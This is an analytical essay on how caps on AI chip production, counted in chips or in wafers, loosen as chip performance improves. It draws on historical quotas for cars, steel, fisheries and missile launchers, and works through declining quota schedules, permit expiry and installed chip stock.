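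Nvidia planned to enlarge the package again with the four-die Rubin Ultra on its 2025 roadmap, which would have doubled the computing power admitted under a unit cap without loosening a wafer cap. HWCooling relays reports that Nvidia has cancelled the four-die package because of technical problems. If so, and if Nvidia finds no other way to enlarge the package, the two caps will loosen at the same speed for another generation. The protection a wafer cap offers against bigger packages is worth having only to the extent that manufacturers would otherwise build them.

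### Why the loosening comes in steps

Every few years, a new manufacturing process lets designers fit many more transistors into the same area. Compute per wafer tripled with the H100, which moved Nvidia from the 7 nm family to the 5 nm family. It rose by a quarter with the B200, which stayed in the 5 nm family, and 3.5-fold with Rubin, which moved to 3 nm.

Process improvements explain only part of Rubin's gain in TPP over Blackwell. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's July 2026 account of the architecture, and Blackwell has 208 billion. That is a 62 percent increase, while TPP rose by 250 percent. Much of the remainder comes from the design. Nvidia doubled the number of operations that each Tensor Core, its matrix unit, performs per clock cycle, which by itself accounts for a factor of two in the 3.5-fold increase in TPP. The extra circuits also use transistors, so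 the effects of process and design can't be separated cleanly.

The gain in 16-bit speed gives some indication of what the manufacturing process contributed. Rubin performs 4,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, 60 percent more than the B200's total of about 2,500 trillion. That is almost the same as the growth in transistors. The rest of the 3.5-fold gain exists only in the shorter formats, because Nvidia chose to give them the space. Measured by 16-bit speed, a wafer cap would have loosened by 20 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin, well under half the rate measured by TPP.

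The B300 improved on its predecessor without a new manufacturing process. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia replaced many of the 64-bit arithmetic units, which scientific computing needs and AI does not, with 4-bit units. TPP per wafer rose by 50 percent, entirely from the gain in 4-bit performance.

Steps of this size make an average rate a poor guide to any particular year. Suppose a wafer cap had begun in early 2023, when a wafer of H100s held a million TPP. By mid-2026, a regulator measuring at 8 bits would have seen compute per wafer grow by 26 percent, or about 7 percent a year, and might have concluded that the cap hardly needed attention. Once Rubin has replaced Blackwell, the same regulator will see 4.4 times the original figure, which works out to an average of 46 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin.

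In practice the change is less abrupt, because old and new chips overlap. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. If Nvidia gave 60 percent of its wafers to the B300 and 40 percent to Rubin, the average wafer would hold 2.9 million TPP, which is proportionally about halfway between the figures for the two chips. Companies also change process at different times, which ought to smooth the industry's average, though less than usual this time. AMD had moved to 3 nm with its MI350X and Google with the TPUv7, but Chiam and colleagues expected all the main accelerator families to be on 3 nm or moving there in 2026.

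A regulator would at least have warning of the next step. TSMC began selling 3 nm wafers in 2023, mostly for phones and personal computers, about three years before Rubin shipped. AMD plans to build the compute dies of its MI400 at 2 nm, another process that phone makers are adopting ahead of most AI companies. The timing of the next step is therefore easier to predict than its size, which depends on design decisions that companies keep private.

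### What published estimates imply

Epoch AI's wafer figures allow a rough check on the calculation. They imply that the world's fabs produced about 2.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four largest AI chip designers used about 7.1 percent of these in 2024 (177,000 wafers) and 10 percent in 2025 (383,000), a 2.16-fold increase. (Epoch AI elsewhere gives 12 percent for 2025, but that is a share of a smaller total, 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and comes to nearly the same number.) By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that growth by the increase in wafers gives a gain of about 16 percent in compute per wafer.

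That is close to the 12 percent a year calculated for the step from the H100 to the B200, which was the main change in Nvidia's products at the time. Leaving out unsold chips hardly changes the result. Nvidia made about 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could no longer sell to China, and it still had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about timing, roughly half the wafers for those H20s and most of those for the H200s belong to 2025, and the rest to 2024. The unsold chips therefore make up about 5 or 6 percent of the total in each year.

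AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development from 2025, estimates faster growth. It puts the average AI chip's performance density, its TPP per unit of die area, at 0.66 times the H100's in 2023, 0.9 in 2024 and 1.22 in 2025. When yield is constant, growth in performance density equals wafer erosion, so the forecast's baseline implies an erosion rate of 35 percent a year. It attributes another 65 percent a year to higher production. If Epoch AI's figures are about right, the forecast seems to attribute too much to better chips and too little to more wafers for 2025. For 2027 it may attribute too little to better chips, since growth of 35 percent a year would bring the average chip to 2.2 times the H100's density by then, and Rubin is already at 4.4.

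These estimates suggest a planning figure of about 40 percent a year. That also fits the central guess for units, which is that the average chip improves by 60 percent a year, in line with what Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers. If silicon per package grows by 12 to 19 percent a year, performance per wafer improves by 34 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, the computing power allowed by an unchanged wafer quota doubles about every two years and reaches 5.4 times its initial level after five. An unchanged unit quota is looser, allowing 10.5 times the initial level after five years at 60 percent.

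The starting level is less certain than the growth. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 7.4 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, which comes to about 283,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 535,000 for the same year. The forecast dates from February 2025, and the two figures may not cover the same products. A government that set its quota from the higher figure would have given Nvidia nearly twice the wafers that Epoch AI thinks it used, which would loosen the cap as much as about two years of erosion at 40 percent a year.

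### How many Rubins come from a wafer

A wafer with 63 candidate dies can supply 31 Rubin packages if every die works, and about 22 if 70 percent do. Published estimates are far lower. Chiam and colleagues calculated that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubins, or between six and seven per wafer, by switching a quarter of its 437,000 3 nm smartphone wafers to accelerators. The same wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s, or 14 per wafer, with a little over half the total TPP of the Rubins.

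Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. According to Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubins, which is equivalent to 400,000 in a gigawatt. Dividing that by the 55,000 3 nm wafers gives about seven Rubins per wafer. Nvidia's figure relies on power-management software, which Nvidia says allows up to 40 percent more chips on the same power supply. Without the software, the result would be about five.

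Yield can't explain a gap this wide. To get from 31 packages down to six or seven, a fab would have to lose four dies in every five, far outside Epoch AI's range. The estimates must include wafers for other chips, and Chiam and colleagues list several that now use 3 nm. Nvidia uses that process for all the silicon in its Vera processor and for the switch chips that connect Rubins within a rack. There is one Vera for every two Rubins. Some of the chips for networks between racks also use 3 nm. Nvidia also counts twelve chips in each Rubin package. Eight are stacks of memory, so four are logic dies, two for computing and two for input and output. Even so, if 70 percent of compute dies work, the supporting chips would have to take about 70 percent of the wafers. That seems a lot, so SemiAnalysis may also have assumed poor early yields or left a generous margin.

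Compute per wafer for Rubin is 4.4 million TPP if the count covers only perfect compute dies, and about 0.9 million if it covers everything these estimates include. That fivefold difference is as large as five years of erosion. A regulator has to decide what counts before a quota in wafers can be meaningful, and then use the same count to compare chips from different years. Comparing the low figure for Rubin with the high one for the H100 would wrongly suggest that compute per wafer had fallen since 2022.

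### Which wafers count

If the law counts only the wafers that compute dies are cut from, a manufacturer can move everything except arithmetic onto other wafers, and each counted wafer will hold more computing power with no advance in technology. Nvidia has already done part of this for its own reasons, with Rubin's separate input-output dies. This may have freed 20 to 30 percent of the main die. If arithmetic units filled that space as densely as they fill the rest, compute per counted wafer would rise by 25 to 43 percent. A manufacturer could also put on-chip memory on other wafers. Patel and colleagues note that this memory hardly shrinks in the move to 3 nm, so a designer loses little area by making it on an older process and stacking it with or joining it to the compute die.

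A law that counts wafers by process has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's supply figures cover 3 to 5 nm because the leading accelerators use those processes for their main dies. AMD makes the input-output dies of its MI325X at 6 nm, so a count limited to 3 to 5 nm would exclude them. In the MI400, AMD plans to combine 2 nm compute dies with 3 nm supporting dies, so a limit on 3 nm wafers alone would cover the supporting dies but not the compute dies.

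Processors and switches matter more because they may use so much silicon. If supporting chips take half of the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubins, a company that moved all those chips to an uncounted process could double its accelerators within the same quota. The processors would be slower and use more power, but a company might well accept that if the cap limited its most profitable product. Epoch AI leaves host processors, network switches and network cards out of its wafer estimates. That suits a study of accelerators, but a regulator who used the same method would also leave those chips uncounted.

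Nearly three-quarters of the roughly 231,000 wafers in Dylan Patel's figures for one gigawatt are memory. A quota on all wafers together would therefore in effect be a quota on memory, and a manufacturer could stay within it by using less memory per chip.

Until recently, a separate limit on high-bandwidth memory would have loosened very slowly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a TPP per gigabyte of 198. Three years later, the B300 had 288 gigabytes and a TPP per gigabyte of 208. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, but its TPP per gigabyte is 486. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the newest generation, used in Rubin, will take nearly four times as much, which would make Rubin's increase in TPP smaller per wafer than per gigabyte.

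But designers can do without this kind of memory. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025 for processing long prompts, has a single compute die, uses cheaper graphics memory and doesn't need CoWoS packaging (Patel, Nishball and Chen 2025, *Another Giant Leap*). It performs 20,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 80,000. A wafer of these dies would hold about 5 million TPP, 14 percent more than a wafer of ordinary Rubin dies. The chip designer Groq, like Cerebras, puts the working memory on the logic die itself (*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*). The two companies' chips use no memory wafers, but their memory takes up a good deal of logic silicon that other companies would use for arithmetic. A logic quota would therefore restrict Groq and Cerebras more than Nvidia, while a memory quota would not affect them.

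A cap also needs to define "wafer", because TSMC makes the interposers for CoWoS packages on 300 mm wafers too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 interposer wafers in 2025, more than the number of logic wafers it used. Including them could more than double the nominal size of a quota on "wafers used in AI chips".

One way to avoid these definitions would be to cap every wafer made on a given process, whoever the customer is. That would have made no sense in 2025, when AI took only about a tenth of advanced logic. It makes more sense now, as Chiam and colleagues expect accelerators and their supporting chips to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, as phone makers move to 2 nm. But AI companies could still get more wafers under such a cap. If total 3 nm output were frozen, the rise in AI's share from 60 to 86 percent would give them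 43 percent more wafers in a single year, on top of any improvement in the chips. After that, AI companies would move to 2 nm as well, and the cap would have to cover that process too.

The least bad definition is probably every logic wafer whose dies end up in an accelerator package, whatever process the fab used. Manufacturers then couldn't avoid the cap by moving to separate input-output dies and older processes, and TSMC's packaging records would show which wafers count. The drawback is that a 6 nm wafer of input-output dies would use as much quota as a 3 nm wafer of compute dies, which would give manufacturers a reason to put everything on the newest process they could get. The definition would still exclude processors and switches in their own packages.

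## How chip makers respond when only numbers are limited

The planning figures of 60 percent a year for a unit cap and 40 percent for a wafer cap come from a market without caps, where a company that wants to sell more computing power can make more chips. Under a cap, it can only put more computing power into each chip or wafer, so limiting numbers might make the cap loosen faster. Economists have studied this response for decades, because governments have often limited the number of imported goods without limiting what each one contains.

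### Why a permit favours the stronger chip

Suppose, using invented prices, that a weak chip equal to one H100 costs $10,000 and a strong chip with 2.5 times the performance costs $30,000. Without a cap, the weak chip is the cheaper way to buy computing power, at $10,000 per H100-equivalent against $12,000. Then suppose a cap makes permission to produce one more chip worth $10,000. The weak chip now sells for $20,000 and the strong one for $40,000, or $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Buyers switch to the strong chip, although neither chip has changed.

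The economist Robert Feenstra (1995) explains in *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy* why the permit adds the same amount to both prices. If a maker earned a larger premium on one model, it would use more of its permits on that model, and the extra supply would lower the premium until the two premiums were equal. The same amount is a smaller percentage of a higher price, so the strongest model's price rises by the smallest percentage.

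The same logic applies to design. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, derives a condition for how far a maker will improve a product when a government limits only the number sold. For small improvements, the maker keeps going until

percentage gain in value to the buyer = extra cost ÷ (unit cost + permit value)

Without a cap, an improvement that adds $2,000 to the cost of a $10,000 chip is profitable only if buyers value the chip at least 20 percent more. If each chip also needs a permit worth $10,000, a gain of 10 percent is enough, because the chip and permit together cost $20,000.

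Chip makers would respond in these ways only if the cap limited their output. They are already short of wafers and memory, so a unit cap set slightly above current output would have little effect at first. If the cap stayed fixed, it would soon limit production, since the largest designers more than doubled their use of advanced wafers in 2025.

Wafers are already scarce, so companies that cannot get enough of them have every reason to get the most out of each one. Nvidia replaced 64-bit units with 4-bit ones and moved input-output circuits to separate dies without any cap. A wafer cap would strengthen this motive. Because the number of chips is not currently limited, a unit cap would give designers a new reason to fit more into whatever counts as one chip.

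A unit cap rewards bigger packages, while a wafer cap doesn't reward package size but favours the newest manufacturing process. A wafer of Rubins uses the same quota as a wafer of B300s but provides 2.3 times the TPP.

Makers also need room to upgrade. A unit cap leaves them plenty in theory, since one chip can be as large as the one Cerebras makes from most of a wafer. Engineering limits may keep other makers' chips well below that size, as Nvidia's reported cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra suggests.

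### Dropping the older model

The quickest response requires no new technology at all. If half the permitted chips are an older model with 40 percent of the newer one's performance, the average chip has 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 70 percent of the newer one's performance. Switching entirely to the newer model raises the total by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 43 percent. In general, with *s* as the older model's share of the chips and *r* as its relative performance,

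gain = 1 ÷ (1 − s × (1 − r)) − 1

The H100 has almost exactly 40 percent of the B200's TPP, so the example describes a choice that Nvidia could have faced in early 2025. Under a wafer cap, the same switch would have gained only 7 percent, because each B200 uses as much silicon as two H100s. The B300 and Rubin, by contrast, both have two compute dies, so a maker that split its output evenly between them could gain 40 percent under either cap by dropping the B300, provided it could get enough 3 nm wafers.

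Dividing the performance of a company's best chip by that of its average chip gives the most it could gain by making only the best one. Nvidia could have gained 4 percent at the end of 2023, when nearly all the chips it sold were H100s or close to it. A year later, when it had just begun selling B200s, the possible gain was about 140 percent. In the third quarter of 2024, replacing the weak H20s made for China with the rest of its range would have raised Nvidia's average by 27 percent. A unit cap would have given Nvidia a reason to abandon the Chinese market or to lobby for permission to sell better chips there.

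Switching early to the newest chip raises a maker's average performance per chip, but the gain does not compound. Makers also retire old models without a cap, as Nvidia did over about five quarters when the H100 arrived, and a cap mainly makes them do it sooner. The gain recurs with each new generation, however, so a maker that always switches early keeps its average closer to its best chip for as long as the cap binds.

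### Cars, trucks and steel

In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel* (Crandall, 1987) describes the agreement as the first overt attempt since the Second World War to protect the American car industry from imports. Japan's trade ministry capped the number of cars each company could export per year, and a small hatchback counted the same as a large saloon.

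*Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) compares Japanese cars, which faced a numerical limit, with compact trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff instead. A percentage tariff raises all prices in proportion, so it should not push makers towards better models. Feenstra found substantial upgrading in the cars and no clear change in the trucks.

Feenstra measured quality by estimating how much buyers paid for a car's weight, width, height, horsepower, transmission, power steering and air conditioning, and then valuing every year's cars at the same rates. The table gives the results from the 1993 paper.

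| Year | Rise in quality index | Estimated permit value per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.3% | No limit yet |
| 1981 | 7.4% | $434 |
| 1982 | 5.0% | $707 |
| 1983 | 4.1% | $1,085 |
| 1984 | 3.4% | $1,096 |
| 1985 | 3.7% | $256 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The index, which tracks improvements within models, rose 25.8 percent from 1980 to 1985, or 4.7 percent a year. The quality of the average car sold, which also reflects buyers moving to more expensive models, rose 31 percent. Carmakers therefore raised quality far more by adding equipment and power to each model than by changing which models they sold.

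It is less certain how much of this the limit caused. The table has only one year from before the limit, and economists disagree about when the limit began to bind. According to Feenstra's 1995 review, Goldberg found that it raised prices by about $1,000 in 1983 and 1984, while Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes found no significant effect on prices until after 1983. If Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes are right, quality rose fastest when permits were worth little or nothing. The same doubt applies to European limits. *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* finds upgrading in France and Germany between 1981 and 1983, although the French limit became strictly binding only around 1984 and the German one not before 1985. Japanese companies may have been preparing for tighter limits or moving upmarket anyway.

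Steel is better evidence on cause because the limit lapsed and came back. Japan and the European Community agreed to limit their steel exports to the United States in 1969. The average price of imported steel rose 15 percent that year, and nearly half of the rise came from a shift to more expensive types. Some of the shift reversed when the agreement broke down in 1971. Quality rose again by 3 percent after the agreement's renewal in 1972, and changes in quality were small and erratic after it lapsed in 1974. Boorstein and Feenstra put the upgrading over the whole period at 7.4 percent, most of it in the first year. Steel is closer to the wafer case than cars are because the limits were in tonnes. It shows that makers can also move upmarket when a quota limits the amount of material.

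### Boats, fishing days and missile launchers

Fisheries provide much longer records, since governments often limit boats or days at sea but let crews choose their equipment. In Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, managers limit the number of boats, the length of the season and, more recently, the size of the nets. Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series*, report that fishing power, the catch a typical boat can take in a day from a given stock of prawns, has risen sixfold since 1970, or about 3.6 percent a year. The fleet has shrunk from more than 300 boats to about 52, but those 52 can catch as much in a day from the same stock as 312 boats with 1970 equipment.

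Much of the recent increase came from putting more into each boat. Between 2008 and 2021, the share of boats towing four nets instead of two rose from 28 to 96 percent, and boats with four nets sweep 56 percent more seabed. Average engine power rose by about a fifth between 2008 and 2022. Earlier, when regulators controlled engine and vessel size, crews switched to longer nets, which were unregulated at the time. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2003), in *Technical efficiency of input controls*, found that this switch made the boats less efficient. The limits did not prompt the invention of the four-net rig, since most of the fleet had towed four nets before 1987. Managers allowed them again in the mid-2000s.

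Fishing power can rise under a limit without the limit causing it. SeafoodSource reports that Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies and found an average increase of 2 percent a year, from innovations such as satellite navigation and fish finders that crews would want under any rules. The prawn fleet's rate is higher, but the studies in such reviews differ too much in period and method for the difference to prove much.

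The Pacific tuna fishery is the most direct test, and its results count against the argument. Since 2008, a group of island states has sold a limited number of fishing days to the large net boats in their waters. *Effort Creep within the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Vidal, Wichman and colleagues, 2021) concluded that each day was becoming 3 to 6 percent more effective per year. Researchers then discovered that crews had increasingly logged days spent searching for fish as days in transit, which made the remaining fishing days look more productive than they were. *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) used satellite tracking of the boats and a newer estimate of the tuna stock, and found no clear increase in effectiveness since the day limits began. Catches per net haul around floating objects did rise before the limits, from 1990 to about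 2007, as crews adopted drifting rafts with tracking buoys.

In the Indian Ocean, by contrast, regulators limited the yellowfin tuna catch and the use of floating rafts, and the productivity of French boats fishing around floating objects rose quickly. Tidd, Floc'h and colleagues (2023), in *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, attribute productivity growth of 8 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to technical change. The two studies use different methods, and access rules in the Pacific also made it harder for boats to follow drifting rafts between countries' waters. Still, this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if day limits sped up improvement.

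Arms control provides an example that doesn't involve a market. The interim agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles and limited those on submarines, but it didn't limit the number of warheads each missile could carry. At the start of 1970, the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers with one warhead each. By 1975 it had fitted 550 of them with the three-warhead Minuteman III, which raised the total to 2,154 warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union first tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1973, and its largest type eventually carried ten.

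The freeze made extra warheads the easiest way to expand, but the technology predated it. The United States tested multiple warheads in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, partly to overwhelm missile defences. The negotiators counted launchers even though both sides knew that a launcher would soon hold more warheads. Similarly, a drafter who capped the number of chips today would be doing so with Rubin already shipping.

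### Could a cap slow improvement?

A limit did not clearly speed up invention in any of these cases. Japanese carmakers fitted air conditioning, prawn crews went back to an old net design, and missile builders deployed warheads they had already tested. These cases are therefore consistent with the opposing view that a cap would slow the growth in chip performance, because makers would have less revenue, less production experience and smaller research budgets.

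Manufacturers would certainly gain production experience more slowly. If wafer use kept growing 2.16-fold a year, as it did in 2025, the total number of AI wafers ever made would double about every eleven months. With production frozen, the next doubling would take nearly two years and the one after that almost four. Manufacturers learn how to raise yield and package large chips by producing them in volume, so progress in these areas would probably slow first. Phone makers' orders used to provide much of the experience with each new process, but AI companies are becoming the main customers for 3 nm wafers, so TSMC's future processes depend more on their orders.

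The effect on research budgets is harder to predict, since a design costs the same however many chips a company sells. Suppose a project costs $5 billion and makes each chip worth $5,000 more to buyers. If the company sells two million chips, the project brings in $10 billion and is worth doing. Under a cap of 800,000 chips, it brings in $4 billion, and the company cancels it unless scarcity raises the value of the improvement to at least $6,250 per chip. That depends on how badly buyers want computing power. If they would pay much more rather than go without, a cap could even increase the revenue chip makers use to fund research.

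The limit on Japanese car exports to America is mildly reassuring about chip makers' profits. Feenstra reports that Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes found only a slight fall in Japanese profits, because higher prices nearly made up for lost sales. But the Japanese companies kept the value of the permits. If a government auctioned chip permits, it would take that value, and makers would have less to spend on research. Fixed quotas for each company may also weaken competition, because a chip maker has less to lose by falling behind when its competitors cannot expand. European carmakers raised their American prices by about a third during the Japanese limit, which suggests that they no longer feared losing sales to Japanese rivals.

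The effect also depends on how severe the cap is. A freeze at today's output would leave research budgets roughly intact but stop their growth, while a cut of 80 percent might shut down whole product lines. In either case, companies can start changing their product mix at once, but slower research would take time to show because they plan products years ahead. Nvidia, for example, published details of Rubin in March 2025, well over a year before it shipped.

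### What uncapped growth rates can forecast

Under a unit cap, a one-time gain of 43 percent from dropping older models can offset a considerable slowdown in research. After such a gain, yearly improvement would have to fall from 60 percent to below 49 percent before the quota allowed less computing power in its fifth year than the uncapped rate implies. Over ten years, a fall to 54 percent would be enough. The innovation argument therefore gets stronger the longer a cap lasts.

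Under a wafer cap, a slowdown in improvement from 40 to 38 percent a year cancels a one-time gain of 7 percent within five years. Dropping the B300 for Rubin, starting from an even split between the two, would bring a gain of at most 40 percent. Improvement would have to slow to 31 percent a year to cancel that gain in the same time.

Larger packages are a separate risk that applies only to the unit cap. Nvidia's silicon per package has grown by 12 to 19 percent a year on average, in a market that offered no special reward for larger packages. If a unit cap led makers to double silicon per package every three years (26 percent a year), and performance per wafer kept improving at 40 percent a year, the erosion rate would be 76 percent a year.

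Growth rates from the uncapped market are thus a better guide to a wafer cap than to a unit cap. Forty percent is a reasonable forecast for wafers, though the rate would likely be somewhat lower if the cap lasted long enough to hold back new processes. For units, 60 percent is closer to a minimum for the first two or three years. A regulator should add the possible gain from changes in the product mix, which it could estimate from sales records before the cap began, and allow for larger packages. After those first years, the forecast depends on how much makers still spend on research, which can't be determined from the cases of car imports and prawn boats.

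## Lowering the quota on a fixed yearly schedule

A regulator who can forecast the erosion rate can cancel it by cutting the quota every year. If compute per item grows at a rate *g*, next year's items will each do (1 + *g*) times as much as this year's. To keep total compute level, the quota has to shrink by the same factor:

next year's quota = this year's quota ÷ (1 + *g*)

yearly cut = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)

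The yearly cut in the quota is always a smaller percentage than the growth in chip performance it offsets. If performance doubles, for example, a 50 percent cut is enough. The two published growth rates for chips, 36 and 60 percent a year, require cuts of 26 and 37.5 percent. The table shows the effect on a quota of one million chips.

| Years since the cap began | Quota if chips improve 36 percent a year | Quota if chips improve 60 percent a year |
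|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 735,000 | 625,000 |
| 2 | 541,000 | 391,000 |
| 3 | 398,000 | 244,000 |
| 4 | 292,000 | 153,000 |
| 5 | 215,000 | 95,000 |

A wafer cap needs smaller cuts. At the planning rate of 40 percent growth a year, the cut would be 29 percent a year, which would reduce a quota of 400,000 wafers to about 74,000 after five years. The cuts could be smaller still under a treaty that also restricted research on better chips, as *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website would. If the restriction held growth to 10 percent a year, a 9 percent annual cut would offset it.

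Neither *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* nor the MIRI draft includes such a schedule, and under the MIRI draft the old number stays in place if the parties disagree. With a schedule, the next cut happens unless the parties agree to stop it. A schedule is also simple, because inspectors only have to count chips or wafers and nobody has to settle each year how fast the latest chip is. A company planning a factory can look up the quota for the year the factory will open. The drawback is that someone has to set *g* correctly in advance.

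### When the forecast is wrong

The error compounds, like the growth itself. After *n* years,

compute admitted ÷ compute intended = ((1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + assumed growth))ⁿ

If a schedule assumes that performance grows 36 percent a year and it actually grows 60 percent, the quota allows 18 percent more computing power than intended after one year and 2.25 times the intended amount after five. The next table gives the fifth-year result for three growth rates. The highest rate, 76 percent, might occur if a cap on units led makers to double the silicon in each package every three years.

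| Growth the schedule assumes | Actual growth 36% | Actual growth 60% | Actual growth 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 100% | 225% | 363% |
| 60% | 44% | 100% | 161% |
| 76% | 28% | 62% | 100% |

If chip performance grows 60 percent a year, an unchanged unit cap allows 10.5 times the original compute in its fifth year. Even the schedule with the wrong forecast prevents most of that loosening.

A cap that is too loose would probably go uncorrected for longer than one that is too tight. Chip makers and their customers would object to a tight cap at once and bring figures, while nobody in the industry would have a reason to mention a loose one. The government should therefore assume a rate of improvement towards the top of the plausible range, at least if it regards excess computing power as the greater danger. The case for a high rate is stronger when the cap limits the number of chips, because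 each cut makes permits scarcer and strengthens the incentive to put more computing power into each chip, which may raise the rate the schedule has to offset.

### Jumps between generations

Progress is uneven, though the arithmetic so far has treated it as smooth. Suppose performance jumps by a factor of 2.56 once every two years, which averages 60 percent growth a year, while the quota falls by 37.5 percent every year. The outcome then depends on where in the product cycle the schedule starts.

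| Year | Quota (chips) | Compute if the schedule starts just after a jump (million H100-equivalents) | Compute if it starts a year before one (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 625,000 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 391,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 244,000 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 153,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cap is too tight every second year in the first case and too loose every second year in the second. In the other years it is at the intended level. This pattern continues indefinitely, even though the forecast of average growth is exactly right in both cases.

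A schedule drafted now, in late 2026, would resemble the second case. Most of Nvidia's recent sales have been B200s and B300s, and Rubin has 2.3 times the TPP of the better of the two. If the starting quota assumed B300s and Rubin fully replaced them within a year, the cap would allow 46 percent more compute than intended after the first cut and 9 percent less after the second. Real changeovers take longer, and companies make them at different times, so the swings would be smaller. A drafter could also base the starting quota on average performance over a whole product cycle. In the two-year example, compute would then alternate between 26 percent above the target and 21 percent below it.

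Letting companies save permits makes the jumps much worse. Under the schedule that starts just after a jump, chipmakers could produce nothing in year 1 and save all 625,000 permits. In year 2 they could then make about 1,016,000 chips, each 2.56 times as fast as the old ones, for a total of 2.6 million H100-equivalents against that year's target of one million. The two-year target is 2 million, and without saving they would have produced only 1.6 million.

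No company would lightly give up a full year of sales, but one might well hold back some permits in the months before a launch. Buyers could unintentionally cause the same result by putting off orders for the older chip while they wait for a better one. Chipmakers would then have unused permits, and if those carry over, each would soon allow 2.56 times as much compute.

The simplest defence is to let permits expire at the end of each year. Delaying a purchase would then reduce that year's compute without adding to the next year's. Shrinking saved permits at the same rate as the quota would not be enough, because 0.625 of a permit for a chip 2.56 times as fast still allows 1.6 times the original compute. Borrowing from next year's quota is less of a worry, because a maker that borrows a permit gains a chip of today's quality and gives up a better one later, although it gets the computing power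 sooner.

Expiry does not affect chips made before the cap begins. Announcing the schedule two years ahead gives everyone two years to stockpile chips, which is a drawback of making the schedule predictable.

### Yearly production or installed stock

A government may care less about yearly production than about the stock of chips that developers can train on. If the schedule succeeds in holding yearly compute at a constant level *C*, and each chip stays in service for *L* years, the stock made under the cap levels off:

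stock = *C* × *L*

If a quota allows one million H100-equivalents a year and chips last five years, the stock levels off at 5 million H100-equivalents. If the quota instead holds the number of chips at one million a year and their performance grows 60 percent annually, the stock rises from 15.8 million H100-equivalents after five years to about 166 million after ten, with five million chips in service both times. At 36 percent growth, it reaches 47 million after ten years.

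The service life, *L*, is an assumption, since Epoch AI says only that it is "several years" and that the exact figure is controversial. If yearly compute were held constant, the stock would settle at 3 million H100-equivalents with a three-year service life and at 7 million with a seven-year one. A cap could also raise *L*, because owners would have good reason to keep old chips running longer once new ones became scarce.

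These figures leave out the chips that already exist when the cap starts, which change the results considerably. If yearly production had been growing 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace, until the cap froze it, most of the stock would be very new. With the last uncapped year's production set to 1, the four years before it contributed 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and 0.026, for a total stock of 1.65 at a five-year chip life. Because almost nothing is due for retirement, the stock keeps growing for years even under a perfect freeze of yearly compute. The middle column of the table shows that freeze. The last column shows what happens if a government immediately cuts yearly compute by two-thirds, to 0.33, the level that sustains a stock of 1.65 in the long run.

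| Years since the cap began | Stock if yearly compute stays at 1 | Stock if yearly compute drops to 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.65 |

Holding yearly compute constant thus lets the stock triple in four years. Even the cut of two-thirds lets it rise by 45 percent before it comes back down. To hold the stock constant from the first day, production would have to match retirements. It would fall to 0.026 in the first year, a cut of 97 percent, and then climb back to 1 by the fifth. No industry could follow that path, and a schedule of falling quotas could not produce it. The MIRI draft's aim of leaving room to replace ageing chips is less generous than it looks, because there would be very few to replace in the first years of a cap.

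A government might also accept some growth and only want it slower, as US officials did in a 2025 export rule with rising TPP allocations. If the target is growth of *h* a year, the cut becomes

yearly cut = 1 − (1 + *h*) ÷ (1 + *g*)

If chips improve 60 percent a year, limiting growth in the computing power produced each year to 25 percent requires cutting the quota by 22 percent a year. If the growth target equals the rate of chip improvement, no cut is needed. An unchanged quota therefore also slows growth, but the rate depends on how quickly designers improve the chips. Deciding what the quota should achieve matters more than forecasting chip improvement precisely, and a treaty that says only that the quota "shall decline" does not specify that aim.

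### The European emissions cap

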